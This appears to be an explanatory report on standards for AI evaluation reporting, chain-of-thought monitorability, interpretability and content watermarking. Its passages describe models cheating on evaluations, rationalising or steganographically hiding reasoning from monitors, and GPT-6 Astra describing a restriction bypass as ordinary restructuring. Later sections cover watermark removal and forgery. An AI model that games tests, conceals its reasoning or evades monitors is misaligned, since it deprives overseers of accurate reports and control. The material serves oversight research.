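Each way of scoring a cheating attempt has a weakness. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate its ability. Counting it as a success gives a model the same credit for finding a hidden answer as for doing the work. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

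According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the lowest estimate puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, while the 270-hour figure is equivalent to nearly seven weeks of full-time work. A reader who saw only one of these figures would think Sol either unremarkable or a huge advance.

METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It instead based its conclusion that Sol could not fully automate AI research on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour estimate and the conclusion, readers would have assumed that the estimate supported the conclusion.

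### What a usable report contains

*STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets out what readers need to know about tests for chemical and biological risks. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies before writing it. It is a research proposal that no standards body has approved. Its 28 criteria cover only benchmark tests, not experiments that measure how much a model helps human participants.

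Suppose a developer wants to know whether its new model could help someone with little training produce a dangerous virus. Testers give the model descriptions of ten failed laboratory experiments, and it correctly explains three. Under STREAM, the developer would have to report much more than the model's score of 30%.

If the model's safeguards were on during the test, it may have refused to answer the other seven questions, and an attacker who got past the safeguards might get much better results. The developer should state which version it tested, whether it later released that version, which safeguards were active, and how hard the testers tried to get around them. Ideally, it should test the model with and without safeguards. Removing them doesn't always raise the score, because the extra training that removes them can make a model less capable.

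Testers can improve a score with better prompts, web search, specialised software or more computing time, so a low score from a hasty test shows little about what the model can do. The developer should describe all the resources testers were allowed, because a determined attacker may have them too.

Readers need to know whether a score is an average over several attempts or the best of them. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%. Readers also need to know how many questions the test had and how the testers graded the answers.

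A model that solves three of ten virology problems is much more worrying if experienced virologists solve two than if they solve nine. For this human baseline, the developer should report how many people took the test, their qualifications, how they were recruited, and what time and resources they had. Experts who are rushed or don't try hard produce a low baseline, which makes the model look more dangerous than it is.

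The developer should publish a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty with each score, for both the model and the human participants.

The developer should say which scores would count as evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether it decided this before the test. Otherwise it could see that its model scored 30% and then set the limit at 40%. The difficulty of the test also matters, because failing an easy test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability, whereas passing one may show little.

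Explaining failed experiments is only one of the skills needed to make a virus, so a score on this test is just part of the evidence about risk. The developer should explain how much weight it gave the test, what other evidence it used, and which results would have changed its conclusion. Under STREAM, the developer should also report how long staff had to consider the results before release and any notable disagreements over them.

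All of this has to appear in the model report itself. A developer gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper, since readers would have to look for it. For each criterion, a report earns one point if it fully meets the requirements, half a point if it meets the minimum, and otherwise none. The points measure only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could earn them all with a thorough account of a bad test or a dangerous model.

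### Three successes in ten attempts

A 95% *confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95% of repeated tests. For a success rate, one common method, the Wilson interval, uses this formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the observed success rate, *n* is the number of attempts, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With three successes in ten attempts, *p* is 0.3 and the formula gives:

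(0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384 = 0.11 to 0.60

The developer's result is therefore compatible with a model that solves anywhere from about one in nine such problems to three in five. If the developer had set its threshold at 50%, the test would not show whether the model was above or below it. With 30 successes in 100 attempts, the interval would narrow to 22–40%, entirely below the threshold.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute recommends reporting confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. Its guidance, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for an interval of 74% to 89%. A second model that answers 87 correctly looks better, but the intervals overlap and the difference may be due to chance.

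The calculation assumes the attempts are independent and the problems are typical of the ones the developer cares about. Ten attempts at one problem would show how well the model handles that problem, but little about how it handles others. An interval also doesn't account for a wrong answer key or a disputed scoring rule. For example, METR's interval of 5 to 40 hours for its lowest estimate of Sol's time horizon doesn't include the 71 hours it estimated after discarding the cheating attempts.

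### Three model reports compared with STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applies STREAM to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, and were among the most detailed at the time. Of the 23 criteria, 8 were fully met by at least one report, another 8 were met only partly, and 7 were not met by any.

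No report gave an example question, fully explained how testers had drawn out the model's abilities, or stated what specific results would have changed its conclusion. For a test on virology, Google reported confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic reported human scores but no confidence intervals. Each company could easily have filled this gap by copying another's report.

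Results on the same virology test, in which models must find mistakes in laboratory procedures, show why the answer format matters. OpenAI used a version with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested that o3 was no better. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later gave both models its recommended version, in which they had to find every correct answer. On this harder version, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but it published its report before SecureBio made its recommendation, so readers could not know how much the choice could matter.

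Reed and colleagues also added human scores to Google's results. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better than human experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the other three. Google had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it had reached expert level. On the virology test, the human experts had taken a harder version than Gemini, so that comparison exaggerates Gemini's performance.

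All three researchers had helped write STREAM, so they were grading companies against their own standard. To limit mistakes, they sent their assessments to the companies and considered any objections. They acknowledged that other people could reasonably grade some items differently. Three reports from 2025 can't show how companies report their tests now, and the researchers had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

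### Guidance from governments

Public bodies have begun to publish advice on the same subject, though mostly on how to run tests. In the United States, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until 31 March 2026 on a draft called NIST AI 800-2. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains that the draft's voluntary practices fall into three stages: choosing the objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

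NAAIMES, an international network of government institutes with members in nine countries and the EU, followed in July with its first guidance for outside evaluators. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the guidance as a complement to the NIST draft, with more advice on drawing out a model's full abilities and on making evaluations comparable.

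The guidance from NAAIMES (2026) covers automated evaluations, in which another language model often grades the answers. Automated grading makes large tests affordable but can introduce errors. McCaslin and colleagues cite research in which automated graders gave higher scores to models from their own family. Under STREAM, developers should therefore name the grading model and say whether they checked its grades against those of human experts or another automated grader.

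### Keeping test questions secret

Like the risk of helping attackers, *contamination* is a good reason for developers to keep test questions secret. Public questions can end up in the training data of later models, which may then answer from memory.

To address contamination, Esposito and Zhang (2026) propose in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that evaluators keep the questions currently in use secret but disclose their procedures: who runs the benchmark, how they write the questions, what qualifications the writers have, how they check for contamination, and when they retire questions that have become too easy.

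Their argument rests on a mathematical model of how well a question can distinguish between the best AI models:

discriminating power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

The question's difficulty is *θ* and the ability of the best models is *c*. The function *φ* is largest when the two are equal, because a question that every model gets right, or every model gets wrong, doesn't show which models are better. Exposure, *z*, runs from 0 for a question that developers and models could not have anticipated to 1 for one that has become completely predictable. A question with an exposure of 0.8 keeps a fifth of its discriminating power. Testers can publish their procedures without raising *z*, but publishing the questions raises it.

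Esposito and Zhang also conclude that open procedures improve benchmarks by making the people who run them more accountable. This is plausible, but they assume it in their equations and don't test it. Their data cover pay on a platform that hires professionals for AI work, where the hardest quarter of tasks paid a premium about 28 percentage points higher than the easiest quarter. This supports their claim that good new questions are expensive to write, which is a reason to protect the existing ones.

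Keeping test questions secret prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. STREAM asks developers to publish at least one question with a sample answer, and to black out dangerous details such as the name of a virus. Publishing one example carries much less risk of contamination than publishing the whole test. Evaluators could also publish questions once they retire them, so that outsiders could check old answer keys without spoiling the current test.

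The Canadian institute suggests publishing part of a test and holding back the rest. If a model scored 90% on the public questions and 60% on equally difficult secret ones, contamination would be a likely explanation, and the 60% would be the better estimate of its ability. The institute warns that evaluators may have to hold back a large share, because developers can use the public questions to generate similar ones for training.

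According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, NIST announced a programme in July 2026 that tests models on data kept fully secret from their developers. Researchers and other experts can contribute the data, and NIST plans to add language tasks later.

Even if the test questions are kept secret, an account of how testers got past a model's safeguards can help attackers. The Canadian institute therefore recommends giving the public a general description, trusted bodies such as government institutes more detail, and the developer the full findings so that it can fix the weaknesses.

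STREAM similarly lets a developer leave out sensitive details without losing points if it gives them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and includes that party's statement about them in the report. The public then depends on the third party's competence and its freedom to speak.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how a contract can limit what an evaluator can publish. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post before publication. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, and it considers a check for trade secrets reasonable. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on confidential information, so METR warned the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

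## Making a model's reasoning and inner workings inspectable

A test score shows whether a model gave the right answer, but not how it got there. To investigate this, outsiders can read the *chain of thought*, the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer, or study the calculations inside the model, which is known as *interpretability* research.

### Why the chain of thought can inform a reader

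Most language models are *transformers*, which pass each piece of text through a fixed number of layers of calculation. This limits how much work the model can do before producing the next word. On a hard problem, the model gets around the limit by writing down intermediate results and reading them back as input. Readers of this text see results that the answer may have depended on.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), co-written by staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called the ability to monitor a model's chain of thought a "new and fragile opportunity" for AI safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (Korbak, 2025) gave another reason for optimism: models struggled to keep information out of their chain of thought even when told to. That reason is weaker now, because OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra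 controls its chain of thought better than the model before it.

Suppose that the hiring software from earlier sections runs on a reasoning model. It rejects an applicant, and its chain of thought mentions a lack of management experience. The recruiter can check this against the applicant's CV, but the text may not give the real reason. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways in which it can mislead:

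- *Rationalisation*: the applicant's age determines the rejection, and the model then writes a plausible justification for it.
- *Scaffolding*: the model needs the extra calculation that writing makes possible, but the words do not describe that calculation.
- *Steganography*: the model encodes information in the choice or order of words, where a human reader can't see it.

A chain of thought is *faithful* if it reflects the calculation the model actually performed. Rationalisation, scaffolding and steganography each need a different test. For rationalisation, testers add something to the prompt that changes the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. For scaffolding, they alter the chain of thought and check whether the answers get worse. For steganography, they paraphrase the chain of thought, which keeps its apparent meaning but should destroy any hidden code.

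Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the first kind of test on 12 open-weight models, putting hints into 498 multiple-choice questions and counting how often a model acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. Earlier tests had found acknowledgement rates as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young found that faithfulness varied with a model's architecture, its training and the type of hint, so a single percentage for the faithfulness of AI would mean little.

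### How training and design can make it less informative

If a developer uses reinforcement learning to penalise a chain of thought that mentions cheating, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it.

In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI trained two models the size of o4-mini with rewards or penalties based on their chains of thought. They rewarded the first for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its chains of thought became much shorter, and eventually some consisted of filler words such as "Weasel". The researchers penalised the second only for mentioning three topics, including the exploitation of flaws in its reward. Their tests easily detected the effect on the first model. The second did worse on only one of 13 evaluations, perhaps because the penalised topics seldom came up during training.

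Training can also shape the reasoning text indirectly. A penalty for length encourages the model to compress its reasoning, and a reward for the style of the final answer can affect the style of the reasoning too.

A model's design also affects how much of its reasoning people can inspect. In a *looped transformer*, text passes through the same block of layers several times before the model writes anything, and nobody can read the reasoning that takes place inside these loops. Companies still have a strong reason to use this design, because it can save computing power. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, cites studies in which looped models matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less of it.

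Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking architecture on monitorability* would have companies report their models' *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest calculation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. For an ordinary model with 100 layers, this is roughly the 100 layers of consecutive calculation it can do between one written word and the next. If the model ran 20 of those layers five times and the other 80 once, the figure would be 180. Companies can calculate opaque serial depth from a model's design alone, so it is easier to standardise than any test of behaviour. However, it only measures how much unwritten reasoning a model could do, and doesn't show how much it actually does.

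### One measure, step by step

Guan and colleagues argue that overseers don't need to know whether a chain of thought is fully faithful. They measure *monitorability*, which is how accurately a monitor can identify a particular property of a model's behaviour from what the model writes or does. The monitor is a second language model. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* counts 13 evaluations in 24 test environments, which fall into three types:

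- *Intervention*: testers change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
- *Process*: the model solves a maths or physics problem for which experts have listed every solution they know, and the monitor has to find one of these solutions in the text.
- *Outcome-property*: the result itself reveals what the model did. A program that passes the tests for an impossible coding task must have cheated, for example, and the monitor has to notice.

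The basic score is the product of two rates:

monitorability = true positive rate × true negative rate

The *true positive rate* is the share of cases with the property in which the monitor detects it. The *true negative rate* is the share of cases without the property in which the monitor raises no alarm. The score is the product of the two rates, so a monitor that guesses at random scores 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, and one that always raises the alarm scores 1 × 0, or zero.

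Intervention tests need a more complicated calculation, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer even without the hint. Guan and colleagues give the example of a question with four options and a hint that a Stanford professor chose D. The percentages in steps 1 and 2 are theirs, and the monitor's results in steps 3 and 4 are invented.

1. Without the hint, the model picks D 25% of the time. With the hint, it picks D 85% of the time, so the hint's total effect is 60 percentage points.
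2. Testers can't tell which of the D answers the hint caused, but they can calculate the minimum share: 0.60 ÷ 0.85, or 71%.
3. The monitor reads the chains of thought behind the D answers and attributes 60% of them to the hint. The adjusted true positive rate is 0.60 ÷ 0.71, or 0.85. A monitor that attributed 71% or more would get the maximum of 1.
4. The monitor correctly raises no alarm in 95% of the runs without a hint, and in 85% of the runs in which the model saw the hint but gave another answer. The combined true negative rate is √(0.95 × 0.85), or 0.90.
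5. The monitorability score is 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.76.

This method can overstate how well a monitor performs. The model in the example follows the hint 80% of the time and otherwise guesses, so the hint accounts for 94% of the D answers. A monitor that detected the hint's influence in only 71% of them would still get a perfect detection score. Testers can reduce the problem by asking open-ended questions, because a model is less likely to guess the hinted answer.

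The score also depends on the monitor. Guan and colleagues point out that a monitor that can't read French couldn't monitor a chain of thought written in French, even a perfectly faithful one. A published score is therefore incomplete without the name and settings of the monitor.

### Results for models of 2025 and 2026

Guan and colleagues found most of the 2025 models fairly but not perfectly monitorable. Longer chains of thought generally gave better scores. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did much better than those that saw only the model's actions and final answers. In the tests that needed no software tools, o3-mini best combined a high score with a short text, GPT-5 came second, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did worst.

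All the monitors were OpenAI models, so the writing of other OpenAI models may have been easier for them to interpret. The researchers also had to leave out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 models and Anthropic's Claude 4 series, because those companies gave customers only summaries of their models' reasoning.

They found no lasting decline during the reinforcement learning of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, although the second model's score fell noticeably in the middle of training. Because they had only two training runs, they did not predict what would happen with later models.

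In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability compared to previous models". OpenAI had run the same suite, with a few additions, on Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol:

| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | Lower at most lengths; the gap narrows as the text gets longer |
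| Actions and final answers only | Higher |
| Everything | Lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline came from shorter chains of thought, including more that were empty or nearly empty. With reasoning switched off, Astra could do many more tasks than earlier models, so it has less need to write its reasoning down.

The length of the chain of thought does not explain everything. In one test, the prompt contained a patient's own opinion about the diagnosis. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought, even when as long as Sol's, gave a medical rationale that appeared independent of that opinion. In the impossible coding tasks, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing the restriction. OpenAI does not consider such wording proof of deliberate concealment.

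Kahn reports that part of Astra's architecture is looped, and that OpenAI researchers said they had limited the use of this design to keep the model's reasoning legible. OpenAI says in the system card that it is "quite confident" that changes in architecture do not explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought. That statement leaves open whether the changes help explain why Astra needs less chain of thought.

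Other companies have noticed similar problems. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind called the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging compared to past models", though it still found the text legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. OpenAI is unlikely to have exaggerated the decline in its own flagship model, but outsiders can't repeat the full set of tests.

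Others can repeat some of the tests. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the publicly released ones to a model called Beam and to GLM-5.3-Flash, with 30 responses to each version of a prompt. The two models performed similarly on the process tasks. The report uses separate responses to select the prompts on which an intervention worked and to score the monitor. Using the same responses for both would have favoured prompts on which the effect had looked large by chance.

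### Several numbers with the same name

*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) also reports a "monitorability score", but its formula stops at step 3 of the calculation above, so the example would score 0.85 instead of 0.76. A monitor that attributed every answer to the hint would get a perfect 1 under this formula and zero under Guan and colleagues' formula.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) measures whether a person can read a model's chain of thought and whether it contains all the reasoning needed for the answer. It explicitly leaves faithfulness to other tests. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) suggests that the results of faithfulness tests depend on the classifier that judges whether a chain of thought has acknowledged a hint.

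A standard could define the formula for each named metric and require developers to report the monitor, the tasks and the length of the reasoning. A minimum score would be much harder to justify, because nobody has established that a model scoring 0.8 is safe to use for a given purpose and one scoring 0.6 is not.

### Finding a representation inside a model

OpenAI concluded from Astra's results that developers need ways to examine a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Interpretability is one candidate, since it doesn't depend on what the model writes.

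As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. Researchers look for patterns in these numbers that correspond to concepts. For example, they might compare the activations for many sentences about Italy with those for similar sentences about other countries. A pattern that appears only with Italy may represent Italy, but it could also be a by-product that doesn't affect the model's answer.

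Researchers can test whether a pattern inside a model affects its answer by replacing that pattern with another. Suppose someone asks the model which currency was used in 1990 in the country shaped like a boot, and it answers "lira". The researchers run the question again, but replace the pattern for Italy with the one for Japan. If the answer changes to "yen", the pattern matters to the answer. If the answer stays the same, the model probably relies on something else.

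Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the *Jacobian lens*, a tool for finding such patterns. A Jacobian is a table that shows how strongly each output of a calculation responds to a small change in each input. The blog post *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures how activations affect the model's eventual output, averaged across many contexts. This identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it goes on to mention them.

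If the lens showed that the concept of age was active while the hiring software's model assessed an applicant, but only experience appeared in its chain of thought, an inspector would have a reason to look further. The inspector would still have to intervene on the model to find out whether age had affected the decision.

The researchers, who work at Anthropic, compare these representations to the *global workspace*, a neuroscientific theory of how information becomes available for report and deliberate reasoning. Anthropic invited two of the scientists behind that theory, Dehaene and Naccache, to comment on the paper, which they did in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). The research was still in progress and changed partly in response to their questions. This is more scrutiny than most company research gets before publication, but Anthropic chose the reviewers.

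The result does not establish that a model is conscious. *J-Space*, an independent explanation that repeats a small example on an open model, says the result does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

The lens also gives an inspector only a partial view of the model. It looks for concepts that the model could put into words, and most of the processing happens outside that set. An average over many contexts could also miss a pattern that has an unusual meaning in one of them. So finding no sign of age in the hiring case would not prove that age had played no part.

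Interpretability is less ready for standardisation than monitorability. Inspectors need access to a model's activations, which companies seldom give to outsiders. A standard would also need to specify, for models from several developers, how often a method finds a concept that isn't there or misses one that is. A standard could already require developers that cite interpretability evidence to name the method and state whether they tested the finding by intervention.

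### Explainability standards

Standards bodies have worked on explanations of AI decisions for years, but mostly for models other than language models. A typical explanation for a credit-scoring model lists the facts that most affected an applicant's score, such as income and missed payments. Such a list suits a model that turns a few dozen inputs into one number, but it is much less useful for a model that reads a long document, writes pages of reasoning and then runs a series of commands.

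ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in September 2025, describes methods for meeting the explainability objectives of different groups, including industry, academia and policymakers (ISO/IEC, 2025). It is a *technical specification*, which ISO uses when a subject is still developing or agreement on a full international standard is not yet possible. The committee had a draft by October 2024, a month after OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, and revised it in March 2025.

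The IEEE published a guide to explainable AI, IEEE 2894, in 2024. Under its graded standard, IEEE 7001, an assessor can easily check that a system gives an explanation, but not that the explanation is faithful. Hint tests like those of Young or of Guan and colleagues could help assess faithfulness, since they check an explanation against a known influence on the answer.

### Statements on training with reasoning traces

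Readers have less reason to trust a model's chain of thought if the developer has rewarded or penalised its content, and they can rarely find out for themselves whether this happened. Guan and colleagues penalised a model for mentioning three topics, and it still passed nearly all of their tests. An outsider would not know which topics to check.

Developers' own statements are therefore the main source of information, and they are voluntary. Guan and colleagues wrote that OpenAI and others do not apply "direct style or content pressures" to the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. In Astra's system card, OpenAI says it is "fairly confident" that there were "no significant direct CoT grading pressures". This wording is more cautious, and it leaves "significant" undefined.

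Both statements concern direct pressure, so they don't rule out effects from length limits or from rewards for the final answer. Other stages of training can also affect the chain of thought. Guan and colleagues mention *deliberative alignment*, a method that includes one round of selecting training examples partly by the content of their reasoning. A developer could use it and still truthfully say that its reinforcement learning put no direct pressure on the chain of thought.

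Davies and Bearman left training pressure out of their five recommended disclosures because they consider it hard to verify from outside and expect companies to resist disclosing commercially sensitive training methods. These are sound reasons not to require a detailed account of the training. But a company could state which stages used the chain of thought in a reward, and for what purpose, without revealing much to competitors. An auditor with access to the training code could check the statement.

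### Whether to require these measures now

Supporters of early rules worry that companies will give up readable reasoning one by one. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, told OpenAI's chief scientist that other companies might go further with opaque designs even if OpenAI did not. Kahn quotes him calling for an industry standard with "thoughtful technical specifications". A company that accepts a somewhat less efficient model to keep its reasoning readable needs to know that its competitors will do the same.

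Davies and Bearman want developers to report on five things in their system cards: outside access to the chain of thought and relevant details of the architecture, readability, faithfulness, how much harmful behaviour the monitor misses, and how much the chain of thought helps the monitor. They argue that this would be a small burden, because at least one leading developer has already reported on each. But their audit found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each report fully on only the last item and partially on the other four.

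Access is the hardest of the five. Competitors could train their own models on raw reasoning, which also sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. Davies and Bearman would therefore limit access to qualified outsiders such as governments and accredited researchers. Several developers already gave METR this kind of access in early 2026, when they shared raw chains of thought for a risk assessment.

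The case for waiting to set a standard is that measures of monitorability are new and models may not stay monitorable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, puts research first in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), though it also recommends developing measurement standards and using the results in release decisions. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says developers should prepare for losing the ability to monitor chains of thought. A standard written around today's models could be out of date by the time committees approve it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also expects monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. If he is right, a rule against looped designs would leave much of the problem unaddressed.

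A required minimum score could make matters worse. A developer whose model fell short would be tempted to train its chain of thought to look more informative, which can make it less trustworthy. Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing particular tests partly for this reason, but this flexibility makes it harder to compare companies.

Requiring developers to publish their results, along with the test conditions and a statement on training, carries less of this risk than requiring a minimum score. It would also protect less, because a developer could report a poor result and still release the model. OpenAI reported the decline in Astra's monitorability on the day it released the model.

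## Marking AI-generated content

A developer's disclosures about its model don't help someone who comes across a picture online and wants to know whether an AI made it. Suppose somebody uses an image generator to make a realistic photograph of a collapsed bridge and posts it as news. Readers can find out that it is artificial only if four things happen:

1. The provider of the generator adds a mark to the picture.
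2. The mark survives downloading, editing and posting.
3. A platform, a journalist or a reader runs a detector that finds the mark.
4. Someone displays the result in a form that readers notice and understand.

A mark shows readers only where a picture came from. It doesn't show whether the accompanying text is true, since an authentic photograph can have a false caption and an AI illustration can accompany a true report. The absence of a mark shows even less, because the picture may have lost its mark or come from a generator that never added one.

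### Metadata, watermarks, fingerprints and labels

*Signed metadata* is information attached to a file, with a digital signature that reveals tampering. The main specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. When the generator saves the bridge picture, it writes a record of which program made the picture and when, and calculates a *hash*, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. It then signs the record and the hash with a secret key. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone edits the picture in a program that supports C2PA, that program adds a second signed record that refers to the first.

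Metadata is easy to remove. A screenshot copies the picture without it, and many programs and websites discard it when they save or compress a file. Forging a signature is very hard, but a forger may be able to get a real signature on a false record. In September 2025, Nikon revoked the certificates for one of its cameras after a user showed that its multiple-exposure mode could produce a validly signed file from a picture the camera had not taken.

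A *watermark* is a pattern hidden in the content itself, in tiny changes to pixels, sounds or word choice, so it can survive a screenshot. Attackers can remove an image watermark by adding noise to the picture and having another AI model reconstruct it. In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) removed 93% to 99% of the marks made with one scheme, RivaGAN, while older attacks removed at most 3%. A forger can also try to copy a watermark onto an authentic photograph to make people think it is fake.

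A *fingerprint* is a compact description of a picture that the provider stores in a database and compares with pictures people submit later. The fingerprint isn't in the picture file, so nobody can strip it out, but heavy editing can prevent a match. Forgers can also construct an unrelated picture with the same fingerprint, as researchers did with Apple's NeuralHash system in 2021. The database creates a privacy risk because it holds traces of what people have generated.

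People can see a *visible label*, such as the letters "AI" in a corner, without a detector, but anyone can crop it out or add one to a real photograph.

### The arithmetic of a text watermark

Plain text can't carry metadata, and it has no pixels to alter, so a watermark has to affect which words the model chooses. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) set out a simple way to do this in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Before the model writes each token, the program uses the previous token and a secret key to divide the vocabulary at random into favoured tokens and the rest. It then makes the favoured tokens slightly more likely. Readers notice nothing, but someone with the key can count the favoured tokens and calculate how unusual the result is:

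z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here *G* is the number of favoured tokens, *T* is the total number of tokens, and *γ* is the share expected by chance. Suppose that a text has 200 tokens, that half of the vocabulary is favoured each time, and that the detector counts 130 favoured tokens. Chance alone would give about 100, so:

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 30 / 7.07 = 4.24

About one in 90,000 unmarked texts would score this high, so a detector that flagged texts at this score would wrongly flag about 110 in a collection of ten million unmarked texts. If the collection also contained 1,000 marked texts and the detector found them all, about one in ten flags would be false. Raising the threshold to about 5.2, or 137 favoured tokens, would reduce the expected number of false flags to one in ten million, but the detector would miss more of the marked texts.

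Length matters as much as the threshold. A 50-token text with the same 65% share of favoured tokens scores only 2.12, and about one in 59 unmarked texts would score at least that high. The score of the 200-token text would also fall to 2.12 if someone rewrote half of it and the new half contained favoured tokens only at the chance rate, because the expected count would fall to 115.

The calculation also assumes that each token is independent evidence. When a text repeats a phrase, the calculation counts the same chance match each time, so a detector should count repeated sequences only once. Where only one continuation makes sense, as in a famous quotation, the watermark cannot influence which token is chosen.

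### Newer schemes and robustness tests

Later schemes try to leave the quality of the text unchanged. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes one from Google, called SynthID-Text. The program draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, using secret scoring functions to pick the winner of each round. The final winner becomes the next token. The method can be set up so that, averaged over the random choices, each token is as likely as it would be without the watermark. Google tested SynthID-Text on nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot and found no significant difference in how users rated marked and unmarked responses.

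Tests of how robust watermarks are have given mixed results. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer and colleagues had people paraphrase texts marked with the 2023 method. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, the detector needed about 800 tokens on average to find the mark, so it could identify a paraphrased essay but would probably miss a paraphrased social media post.

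Forgery is a serious problem for text watermarks. Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, queried watermarked models and worked out enough of the hidden rules to imitate them. For less than $50, they could remove watermarks or add them to other text, with an average success rate above 80%. Their results concern schemes of the 2023 type and don't show how well SynthID-Text would resist such attacks. But a teacher who relied on such a watermark as proof of cheating could punish a student whose essay someone else had doctored.

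### What Article 50 requires providers to mark

A provider that marks its output but offers no way to detect the marks breaks Article 50 of the AI Act, according to the European Commission's guidelines. The technical solution must meet four requirements, as far as this is feasible and taking cost into account:

- *Effective*: people can use it to recognise the system's output.
- *Reliable*: it identifies the output accurately under normal conditions.
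- *Robust*: it still works after ordinary changes and deliberate attacks.
- *Interoperable*: detection works across different systems and marking techniques.

The guidelines exempt standard editing and changes that don't substantially alter the original. Removing red-eye from a photograph or translating a text with AI needs no mark, but replacing a face or summarising a text with AI does. The rule doesn't cover source code, a model's chain of thought or an agent's clicks on a website. These examples will help providers, but the difference between polishing a paragraph and rewriting it will often be a matter of judgement.

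The marks concern how the content was made, and the guidelines say that providers should not process information about its creator in order to mark it. The compulsory mark should therefore not identify, for example, a dissident who uses an image generator.

### Two layers of marking under the Code

The Act does not name a technique, but the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* of 10 June 2026 does, for companies that choose to sign it (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026). Six independent experts, including the chairs of its two working groups, led the drafting. The Code starts from the premise that no single technique currently meets all four requirements.

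Signatories generally have to combine signed metadata with an imperceptible watermark in images, sound, video and documents such as PDFs. If a screenshot removes the metadata from an image, the watermark may remain. For plain text, a watermark alone is enough, and texts of fewer than 200 tokens need none. Fingerprinting is optional and is not enough by itself.

The Code requires established standards for metadata but doesn't make C2PA compulsory by name. It also encourages signatories to add richer information on origin. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media, takes this to mean C2PA and a related specification from the Creator Assertions Working Group.

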